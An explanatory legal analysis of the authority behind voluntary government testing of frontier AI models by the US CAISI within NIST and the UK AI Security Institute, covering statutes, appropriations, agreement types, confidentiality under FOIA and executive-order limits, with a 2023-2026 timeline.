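# Legal authority for voluntary AI safety review programmes

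## What voluntary review is and what legal authority it needs

In a voluntary review programme, a government tests or reviews AI models with the developer's consent, and no law obliges the developer to take part. The United States and the United Kingdom both run such programmes for frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Much of the testing happens before the developer releases the model to the public. Officials look mainly for abilities that could affect national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

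Most of these programmes were set up without a specific law. They can still be lawful, since government bodies do many things under general powers. But without such a law, there is no single answer to whether a programme is legal, because it involves several different acts and each needs its own legal basis.

### What happens in a review

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a useful description of US practice. NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing unit.

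The developer starts by giving the testers access to a model that the public can't yet use. Developers frequently give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and testers need a copy without them to find out what the model could do for an attacker who got past the refusals. Evaluators from other agencies may join in, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. The government learns what the model can do, and the developer gets information that it may use to improve the product. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

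Some reviews also limit who may use the model first. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework of this kind. Under section 3, the framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. A developer can give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before it goes to "trusted partners", organisations cleared to use it ahead of its general release.

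### Why governments have relied on consent

The simplest reason US agencies rely on voluntary review is that Congress has not given them a compulsory alternative. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a federal approach built largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and existing agency powers. Members of Congress have proposed bills to make testing before release compulsory, but none had become law when the briefing appeared in July 2026.

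Consent is also practical because an agreement can change as fast as the models do, and NIST has said its own agreements were drafted to allow this. Testers also need the developer's help whatever the law provides, if only because the developer has to supply the version of the model without safeguards.

Companies have their own reasons to agree to review. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a critical legal analysis of the June order, argues that leading firms gain the legitimacy of the state and help write rules that smaller rivals will have to follow. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives a simpler incentive, which is that a company can tell customers its model completed the government's review. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service, companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture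 and training data. The obvious weakness is that a major developer can decline, which leaves a gap in the programme's coverage.

### Four questions

Arguments about whether a programme has legal authority tend to conflate four questions: whether the government may ask a company to take part, whether the particular agency may spend staff time and money on the work, whether it may promise the company something in return, such as confidentiality, and whether it may compel the company to take part. Answering yes to one of these questions settles very little about the others.

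A letter requesting access changes nobody's legal rights, so sending one requires very little legal authority. A US agency must still act under the statute that created it or gave it its tasks, and the US Supreme Court (2022) repeated in a campaign-finance case that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress authorises it. The office that sends the letter should therefore have AI testing, or something broad enough to include it, among its statutory tasks. Courts seldom decide whether it does, because a company that has only received a request has little to sue over. British ministers are freer to make such requests, because the common law lets the Crown do many of the things that a private person may do.

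Some requests are hard to refuse. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and had then dropped the request. Developers could now share their models "without running afoul" of the administration, which suggests that they had not been entirely free to ignore the request. Lawyers call such informal pressure jawboning.

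**Spending.** Here the law is much stricter. Congress grants money in appropriations, and a statute more than two centuries old confines each appropriation to the purposes for which Congress made it. The standard guide is GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017), from the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress. Since no appropriation can list every expense, GAO applies a test in three steps:

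1. The expense must bear a logical relationship to the appropriation, which means contributing directly to its stated purpose or to an authorised function of the agency.
2. No law may prohibit the expense.
3. The expense must not fall within the scope of some other appropriation or funding scheme.

The examples in the guide show how literally GAO applies this rule. Money to buy bison for food also covers slaughtering them, but money to extend and remodel the State Department building did not cover a pneumatic tube to the White House. An expense doesn't qualify just because an official thinks it is a good idea or would save the government money.

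It seems easy to show that an appropriation covers a testing unit inside a measurement laboratory, but other assignments are less clear. Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the Congressional Research Service observed that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in its 2027 budget. A general appropriation for the department's expenses might cover the clearinghouse, but someone has to do that analysis, and the President's signature on the order doesn't replace it. Section 5 makes everything in the order "subject to the availability of appropriations".

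Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI lacked permanent legal standing and that draft bills to write it into law had stalled. This mostly affects how long CAISI will last, because its parent agency has a statute and CAISI can do work that falls within that agency's tasks. But the administration that renamed the unit in 2025 could also close it.

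In return for taking part, a company usually wants a promise to keep its secrets, and how well that promise protects the company depends on the kind of document it appears in. In a contract, each side gives something and intends to be bound, and a court can award damages against a side that breaks the contract. A contract with a US agency also requires that the agency have the power to make that kind of agreement and that the official who signs have actual authority to commit the government. A company that relied on an official who only appeared to have authority will generally lose in court.

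Unlike a contract, a memorandum of understanding usually records what the two sides intend to do, so either can withdraw without owing damages. A document titled "memorandum" may still be a contract if it contains firm mutual promises. US federal laboratories can also use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a special statutory form of contract for joint work with outsiders.

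Neither kind of agreement can expand the agency's powers. GAO describes it as an old axiom that an agency cannot use a contract, grant or agreement for a purpose it could not pursue by spending the money directly. An official's promise also cannot override a statute. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless an exemption applies, so an agency can keep a promise of confidentiality only for information that an exemption covers.

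Executive Order 14409 gives companies little assurance that their confidential information and intellectual property will be protected. Section 3 mentions both, but only in instructions to the officials who were to design the framework. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A developer whose model leaked from a government computer would have to seek a remedy under a signed agreement or another law.

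In the United States, an order that a company must obey needs authority from either the Constitution or an act of Congress. An executive order is a written directive from the President. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), an introduction written for Congress, explains that such a directive has the force of law only when it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Many executive orders do not raise the question of authority over companies because, as the law professor Aziz Huq says in UChicago News' *Trump's executive orders*, they are addressed to officials inside the executive branch, whom the President can already direct. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden issued his main AI order, number 14110, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

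The usual test for a disputed order comes from a case about steel. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman directed the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the seizure unconstitutional. Later courts have relied less on the majority opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts by how they stand to the will of Congress:

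1. The President acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Presidential power is then at its maximum, since it includes the President's own powers and everything that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President has only independent constitutional powers to rely on, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which the two branches may share authority, and in which the silence of Congress may in practice invite the President to act.
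3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Power is at its "lowest ebb": whatever remains of the President's own powers after subtracting those of Congress over the matter.

The steel seizure did not fit the first category, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Jackson ruled out the second because Congress had already passed laws on when the government may seize property, and Truman had used none of the procedures in them. He therefore placed the seizure in the third category, where it failed.

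An order requiring every frontier developer to submit its models for review before release would fall in the second category at best, unless a statute authorised it. Executive Order 14409 does not require this, and section 3 expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Congressional silence has sometimes supported presidential authority in the second category. Richards gives the example of public land. By 1910 presidents had issued at least 252 orders reserving land without specific statutory authority, Congress had let them stand, and the Supreme Court treated that long acquiescence as consent. Compulsory review of AI models has no comparable history.

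Just Security concludes that the administration could not lawfully have made its June order mandatory without a statute, and predicts that courts would have blocked an attempt at once. A recent ruling supports that prediction. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that an emergency-powers statute did not let the President impose tariffs, even though it let him "regulate" importation. The parallel is imperfect, and a government lawyer defending an AI order would stress that tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, and that only three justices joined the part of the opinion that requires especially clear authorisation for powers of great economic and political significance.

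Existing statutes might supply some of the missing power. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act, under which the President can make companies prioritise defence contracts and can allocate materials, services and facilities. President Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat plants running during the pandemic, and President Biden's 2023 order used it to demand reports from developers of very large models. It is unclear whether the Act could be used to require 30 days' access to an unreleased model. Export-control law is another possible source of power, and the government has already used it against a frontier developer.

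### The same request in four versions

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, plans to release a new model on 1 March 2027, and a federal testing office wants access to it from 30 January, 30 days before release.

The office could simply write to Alder and ask to do the testing. To do this, it needs a founding statute broad enough to cover the work and an appropriation that can pay the testers. Alder may refuse, or agree and later withdraw, without legal penalty. If it agrees, it gets no special promise of secrecy, so its trade secrets have only the protection that general law gives to those held by the government.

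The office could offer a contract instead. Alder would promise access from 30 January, and the office would promise to keep the model on secure machines, show the results only to named agencies and send Alder its findings by 1 March. All the legal requirements from the first version would still apply. The office would also need the power to make this kind of agreement, a signatory with authority to commit the government, and terms that FOIA and other statutes permit. Alder could decline to sign, but it would breach the contract if it signed and then backed out.

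A third way is to make something Alder wants, such as a federal research grant, conditional on access. The office then needs authority to add that condition, which must come from the statute behind the grant. Richards describes a case in which such authority was missing. President Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, those that limit their help with immigration enforcement, and San Francisco sued. A federal appeals court applied Jackson's categories and ruled against the President, because Congress controls spending and had not authorised the condition. The government would have more freedom if it were buying Alder's software, since a buyer can ask to test what it buys, though procurement law would still set limits.

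Finally, the office could order Alder to hand over the model and delay the release until the review ends. For this it needs an act of Congress authorising the order, or a presidential order based on such an act; its power to run tests and its budget are not enough. Even with that authority, Alder could raise constitutional objections, including due process and perhaps free speech. Without such an act, Alder can sue the officials who try to enforce the order, and the court will begin with Youngstown.

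In real cases, it is harder to tell whether a company agreed freely or under threat. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two models by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic out of public use. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats the earlier action as an implicit threat behind every later request, and so calls the system voluntary in name only. The sequence of events fits that reading. OpenAI's statement mentions a request and no threat, but one would expect that whether or not the company felt threatened.

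### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary pledges on safety testing at the White House.
- November 2023: Britain announces its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute; the US unit of the same name also dates from 2023.
- August 2024: The US institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* recounts.
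- June 2025: The Trump administration renames the US institute CAISI.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and a shutdown of 19 days follows.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6; the government clears a broad launch by 8 July.
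- 14 July 2026: The government announces GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse that grew out of the June order.
- 31 July 2026: The "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", written under the June order, bears this date.
- 10 September 2026: The framework is still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026); its records are the subject of a FOIA lawsuit.
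- September 2026: A White House accord follows the pledges of 2023.
- 11 October 2026: Word emerges that Washington has dropped its request to keep unreleased models from the British institute.

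## The US Commerce Department's testing agreements with AI developers

Congress has passed no law for CAISI itself, so the unit's authority to test models comes from the statutes of its parent agency, NIST, which are mostly about measurement and technical standards.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the unit within NIST as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, following the President's 2023 order on AI. Its first agreements with developers came on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce models' risks. The institute planned to work closely with its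 British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

The journalist Fiona Jackson (2024) described these memoranda as not legally binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. That is the normal reading of a memorandum, though only the text could settle the question.

NIST presented the agreements as building on its long history in measurement science, the 2023 executive order and the companies' voluntary pledges to the White House, but it did not cite a statute. Less than five months later President Trump rescinded the order, and NIST continued its work. This was legally unremarkable because Congress had not changed NIST's own powers.

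On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" being imposed in the name of national security and promised to free innovators from them. The Commerce Department kept the unit inside NIST and gave it tasks that included guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

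Testing continued after the change of tone. CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems, and NIST cited blog posts in which both companies described the resulting improvements. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more work. NIST counted seventeen separate tasks for CAISI in the plan, including security research, national security evaluations and analysis of global competition in AI.

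The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST said they built on the earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. CAISI therefore had agreements with five leading American developers.

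### Which document each partner signed

The type of document used for the three newest agreements is not public. NIST's announcement calls them only "agreements", which could mean memoranda, CRADAs or something else. NIST has named the type of document in other cases. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (NIST, March 2026) describes joint research with a non-profit that builds software for computing on data that the owner keeps private. The aim is to let evaluators test a system even when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. NIST also specified that CAISI's work with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, is under a memorandum of understanding on evaluating AI at the procurement stage.

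| Partner | Date | Document, as far as is public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024, updated by May 2026 | Memorandum of understanding with each company |
| OpenMined | March 2026 | CRADA |
| General Services Administration | By June 2026 | Memorandum of understanding |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Not stated |

NIST's announcements of the agreements with developers summarise the terms but don't reproduce them. They omit how long CAISI has access to a model, who else in government sees the results, and how either side can end the arrangement. Quite a few people could see the results, since CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from across the government who regularly give feedback on evaluations.

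### What NIST's statutes allow

Section 272 of title 15 of the U.S. Code sets out NIST's general powers. It authorises the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to take all actions "necessary and appropriate" for the purposes of the chapter, and then lists thirteen functions. These are the ones that matter most for AI testing:

- NIST may enter into contracts, CRADAs, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", on whatever terms it finds appropriate. Other transactions are flexible agreements outside many of the usual rules for federal purchasing and grants. Congress added them to the list in 2022.
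- It may develop methods for testing equipment and systems.
- It may advise government and industry on scientific and technical problems.

A further list of thirty-two activities includes research on test methods for computers, and its last item covers similar activities that the director considers appropriate.

Neither list has an entry for testing a large company's finished product. The closest entries allow NIST to test and certify measuring apparatus and to evaluate promising inventions that inventors and small companies submit. So the case for CAISI's authority has to combine several general powers.

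In January 2021 Congress gave NIST a mission on AI, now section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. NIST must advance standards, guidelines and "associated methods and techniques" for AI. Its director may support measurement research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their resistance to deliberate attack, and on benchmarks and auditing methods. Since 2022 the director may also establish testbeds to examine what causes these systems to fail, malfunction or be compromised by an attacker.

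Testing a model with its developer's consent looks well within the law. Developing a benchmark for dangerous capabilities requires running it on models that might have them, and a laboratory with the power to advise the government can presumably report the results. A sceptic could reasonably object that this is a mandate to help write standards, and that finding out whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon is a job for a security agency. Section 278h-1 never mentions national security, and much of it is about supporting work on voluntary standards. The argument for legal authority weakens as a programme moves away from measurement. A power to decide which customers may use a new model first would be much harder to find in these sections.

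The AI section also authorised funding, rising from $64 million for fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million for 2025, but none for later years. This gap doesn't make CAISI's work unlawful, because an authorisation of this kind states what Congress may later provide, and Congress can still appropriate money after it expires. CAISI's actual funding is small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, put it at about $15 million for the year, of which $10 million came from appropriations and the rest was one year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund.

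Neither section lets NIST force a company to cooperate, whether by demanding a model, fining a developer or postponing a launch. Even the AI risk management framework that Congress told NIST to write had to be voluntary, and Congress barred NIST from using it to require particular products. Transformer observed that nobody at the frontier companies, or elsewhere in the federal government, is legally required to listen to CAISI.

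A company may fear that information it shares with a laboratory will be used to regulate it, and Congress has addressed that fear in one area of NIST's work. When a company gives NIST information for its voluntary standards on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, section 272 forbids any federal, state, tribal or local agency to use that information to regulate anyone. The AI section has no matching rule, so a developer that lets CAISI test a model has no general promise in NIST's statutes that another part of the Commerce Department won't act on the result. Testing and regulation can happen close together. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the department's export controls took it offline in June 2026, though Transformer also judged that the evaluations had little influence on that decision.

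### How a CRADA works

Congress created the CRADA in 1986 so that federal laboratories could do research with outsiders, companies above all. The rules are in section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, and for a laboratory that the government runs itself, as NIST is, the process goes roughly like this:

1. **The laboratory chooses a partner.** This can be a company, a university, a non-profit, a state government or another federal agency. The director must give special consideration to small firms, and preference to businesses located in the United States that agree to manufacture any resulting products substantially there.
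2. **The two sides define the work.** A CRADA covers specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. It can't be a procurement contract under another name.
3. **They agree who contributes what.** The laboratory may provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not pay the partner. The partner may contribute any of these things and money as well.
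4. **They divide the rights to inventions.** The partner can keep an invention that its own employees make alone, normally in return for giving the government a free licence to use it. For an invention by a laboratory employee, the partner must get the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field.
5. **The agency head may review the agreement.** If the head wants the chance to reject or change it, the agreement must allow 30 days for this, and the head must explain any rejection or change in writing.
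6. **The agency keeps a record.** It must do so for every CRADA. Section 3710a doesn't require it to publish the record or the agreement.

To test a frontier model, the laboratory would provide its evaluators and secure computers, and the developer would provide the model and probably some engineers. Inventions would matter less than in a joint project on batteries, for example, and the agreement appeals to an AI company mainly because it keeps information secret.

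Section 3710a flatly prohibits the government from disclosing trade secrets, or confidential commercial or financial information, that it obtains from a partner during the research. This prohibition has no end date.

Information that the joint work produces gets weaker protection. The laboratory's director may protect it for up to five years after its development, including by exempting it from FOIA, but only if it would have been a trade secret or confidential business information had the partner supplied it. The agency can extend the total to 30 years if the information might reasonably need that long to reach the market. Congress added the longer period in 2021 and gave nuclear technology as its example. A language model seems unlikely to qualify, since developers usually bring one to market within months.

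Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, had signed a CRADA, and on 15 February 2027 the testers found that its model could break into a common type of hospital network. The prohibition would cover the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, for as long as they remained Alder's trade secret. NIST could withhold the finding about hospital networks from FOIA requests until 15 February 2032 at the latest, if the finding counts as confidential business information. It probably does if Alder would have kept the same result to itself. But this five-year protection is optional, so NIST could publish the finding the next day unless the agreement promised otherwise.

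If Alder had signed only a memorandum, the finding would be more exposed to disclosure under FOIA. The exemption for business secrets covers information that the government obtains from somebody else, so it fits Alder's training notes much better than a discovery by a government tester. The CRADA statute solves this problem by treating the discovery as if Alder had supplied it. Without a CRADA, other exemptions might still help, especially the one for classified information. But a CRADA is clearly safer for a developer on this point, so it is a little surprising that OpenAI and Anthropic have memoranda, though each memorandum may be accompanied by a second agreement.

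### What CAISI has published

By May 2026, CAISI had published evaluations of several Chinese models. It published one evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model from November 2025. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them, so CAISI could test them without an agreement and owed their developers no confidentiality.

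The public depends heavily on what companies choose to report about American models tested under these agreements. Developers usually publish a document with each major model, called a system card or model card, describing how they tested it. Transformer reviewed the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute and none to CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing that the British institute had missed, or the companies may have left its findings out, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluations.

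NIST also runs a consortium on AI measurement, whose members join through cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). The consortium had grown to about 280 organisations when NIST renamed it in May 2026. NIST asked members to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

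None of this breaches NIST's statutes. Section 272 permits NIST to publish technical data that are important and not available elsewhere, but does not require it to.

### The halt in June 2026

On 9 June, within a week of Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The report, also published by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on people familiar with the matter. They said CAISI was still testing models and coordinating with other agencies, but that the loss of its public work had put its future in doubt.

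The same people said that the White House had already made CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while officials finished the order. Transformer likewise reported that the Commerce Department had removed the page in May without explanation. The agreements may have been unaffected, since deleting a web page doesn't cancel a signed document.

Some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over model evaluation, and some were annoyed that the June order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was working closely together, which didn't address the instruction. A simpler possibility is that officials wanted time to decide which results were safe to publish, because the order had just made the benchmark for cyber capabilities classified.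 That would justify withholding some assessments, but it is a weaker reason for removing an announcement that contained no test results.

On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure, praised the National Security Agency's expertise, and noted that the June order lets the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. He argued for openness mainly on competitive grounds, saying that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and to allow publication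 "to the extent possible". He didn't argue that the halt was unlawful, and had no obvious statute to cite.

CAISI published again on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in mid-June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with general abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop tools for cyberattacks. NIST used its own tests and results that Z.ai reported, so the work again needed no agreement.

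So the halt was either temporary or never covered everything. The assessment can't show which, because a Chinese open-weight model is the easiest case for publication. No American company has secrets at stake, and the findings serve the administration's interest in competition with China. The assessment is also little evidence of whether CAISI could publish an evaluation of an American model that it had tested under one of its agreements. There is no sign that Budd's letter, three weeks earlier, changed anyone's mind.

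### What an instruction can take away

Before the halt, officials had also replaced the unit's director without a vote in Congress. In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns to resign after four days in the job, and Chris Fall took over. Burns had previously worked at Anthropic, and some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with that company.

All of this was probably within the executive's power. Congress never passed a law naming CAISI, creating its director's post or imposing a duty to publish, so officials had no such provision to break. Section 272 gives NIST's powers to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, and doesn't mention the National Cyber Director. An instruction from Cairncross would therefore bind CAISI only if the Commerce Department agreed to it or the President insisted. Since they all work for the same President, this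 limit would matter in practice only if the department refused.

Closing CAISI would take more effort but might not require a statute. The Secretary could assign its staff to other work at NIST and let the memoranda lapse. Any money that Congress had appropriated specifically for the unit would be an obstacle, because the department could not spend it on something unrelated.

An instruction would not remove NIST's statutory mission on AI, and officials could not order NIST to reveal secrets it had obtained from a partner under a CRADA. Section 278i of the Code also requires NIST's director to keep one committee in each house of Congress "fully and currently informed" about all of the institute's activities. A halt to publication does not suspend that duty. The committees could use it to ask for the unpublished assessments, although the provision sets no penalty for an inadequate answer and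 doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A law that established CAISI and listed its present tasks would make the unit harder to abolish and would probably help it recruit. The law would not prevent another halt unless Congress also required CAISI to publish.

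The unit has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, and the Commerce Department said it was updating its terms. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies and does not change the wording of statutes. The new name therefore gives the unit no new powers.

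By 24 November the unit's web page gave its name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It was still part of NIST and still described itself as industry's main point of contact for testing. Its listed tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The latest news item on the page was the GLM-5.2 assessment from July.

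## The UK AI Security Institute, a state tester without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute has no founding statute comparable to the one that created CAISI's parent laboratory. It is a unit inside central government, where the Prime Minister can set up, merge and rename departments without a new Act of Parliament.

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK AI Security Institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Ilott and Leung, then leading the institute, recalled in *Our First Year* that world leaders at the summit concluded that powerful AI could cause catastrophic harm. The institute began within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, called it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical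 staff.

The AI Security Institute's testers look for much the same dangers as their American counterparts. Its *Fourth progress report*, from 2024, listed tests covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act autonomously. One cyber test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every step on its own, according to *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026).

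The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from September 2026, states that developers take part voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power.

### The powers of an ordinary person

A US agency can do only what a statute lets it do, but British ministers have other sources of power. One is the royal prerogative, the monarch's old powers that ministers now use, for example to make treaties. Another is the Crown's status as a legal person, which lets ministers acting for it do things that anyone can do, such as hire staff, rent an office or sign a contract.

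The best-known statement of this idea is a 1945 memorandum by Granville Ram, then the government's chief drafter of legislation. Ram advised that a minister may exercise any power the Crown has, unless a statute prevents it. This advice became known as the Ram doctrine.

The doctrine fits AI testing well. A university laboratory could ask Anthropic for early access to a model, promise to keep it secret, hire engineers, run the tests and publish a paper. None of that needs an Act of Parliament, so a minister's staff can do it too. But a university can't order Anthropic to hand over a model or delay a launch. If its researchers broke into Anthropic's servers to get the model, they would commit a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. So the doctrine supports the British programme only while developers agree to take part.

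Many constitutional lawyers dislike the doctrine, mainly because a government isn't much like an ordinary person. It spends public money, and it may be a regulator or customer of the company it is writing to. In a 2008 case about reorganising local councils, Lord Justice Carnwath argued that ministers may use these powers only for the public benefit and for recognisably governmental purposes. The other two judges declined to add that limit. In 2013 the House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended that the government stop using the phrase "Ram doctrine" because it is misleading about the modern law.

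Ram's formula leaves out the limits that public law and human rights law place on ministers. In 1979 an English judge held that the police could tap the telephone of James Malone, an antiques dealer, because no law forbade it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1984 that the lack of a prohibition was not enough, because the state needs a clear legal basis to intrude on private life.

A model test is very different from a phone tap, though, because the developer has agreed to it and can stop. English courts have also accepted much harsher uses of the same powers. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed the health department to keep a non-statutory list of people it considered unsuitable to work with children. Someone could lose a job because they were on that list. The government therefore seems to have a strong case that the testing is legal.

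The democratic objection seems more serious. Parliament has never decided what the institute is for, so ministers can change its purpose on their own. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. By September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, held posts in the Cabinet Office and in a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson was answering press questions about the institute.

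The argument that ministers answer to Parliament for everything the institute does is weaker if MPs struggle to meet the people who run it. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director Henry de Zoete, complained that MPs had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation until September. The date offered fell in a recess, when members were unavailable. NIST's director is required by statute to keep two committees of Congress informed, but no equivalent statute applies to de Zoete.

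### Money and the 1932 understanding

Departments also need Parliament's approval for their spending. Each year they submit estimates to the House of Commons, and Parliament approves the totals in an Appropriation Act. The approved purposes are broad enough for AI research to fit easily into a science budget. In strict law, this approval is normally enough to authorise the spending.

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, has long thought it too easy for departments to take on new functions with only a vote of money, because a single vote on many billions of pounds gives MPs no real chance to debate whether a new function should exist. In 1932 the Treasury agreed with the committee that a specific statute should normally define a department's powers and duties when it takes on a continuing function, especially one with costs beyond the current year.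 The Treasury kept some discretion to depart from this. The understanding, often called the Concordat, is not legally enforceable, but it still appears in the Treasury's handbook for departments, and a department's most senior official may have to explain a breach to the committee.

The handbook makes exceptions for ordinary running costs and for services that are temporary or cheap. In recent editions, these services must last no more than two years or cost no more than £1.75 million a year. The institute might have qualified as temporary in November 2023, but it is now three years old and costs nearly forty times the annual spending limit.

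The government can reasonably argue that an old statute already covers the work. Section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 lets ministers spend money on scientific research and on sharing its results. The institute already treats its work as research for accounting purposes. According to Farrell, it can offer technical experts double the normal civil service salary because it counts the cost as research and development.

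A strict reader of the 1932 understanding would object that an Act from 1965 can't have defined the duties of an AI tester. I think this objection gets stronger as the institute becomes less like a laboratory and more like a permanent safety inspectorate.

### What the memoranda commit each side to

The government has published short memoranda of understanding with three developers, and little of their text concerns testing. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI in public services. On testing, it commits both sides to continue joint research on capabilities and security risks through Anthropic's existing partnership with the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) also covers infrastructure, and its security section lists activities the collaboration "may include",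 such as a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither document guarantees access to a model before its release.

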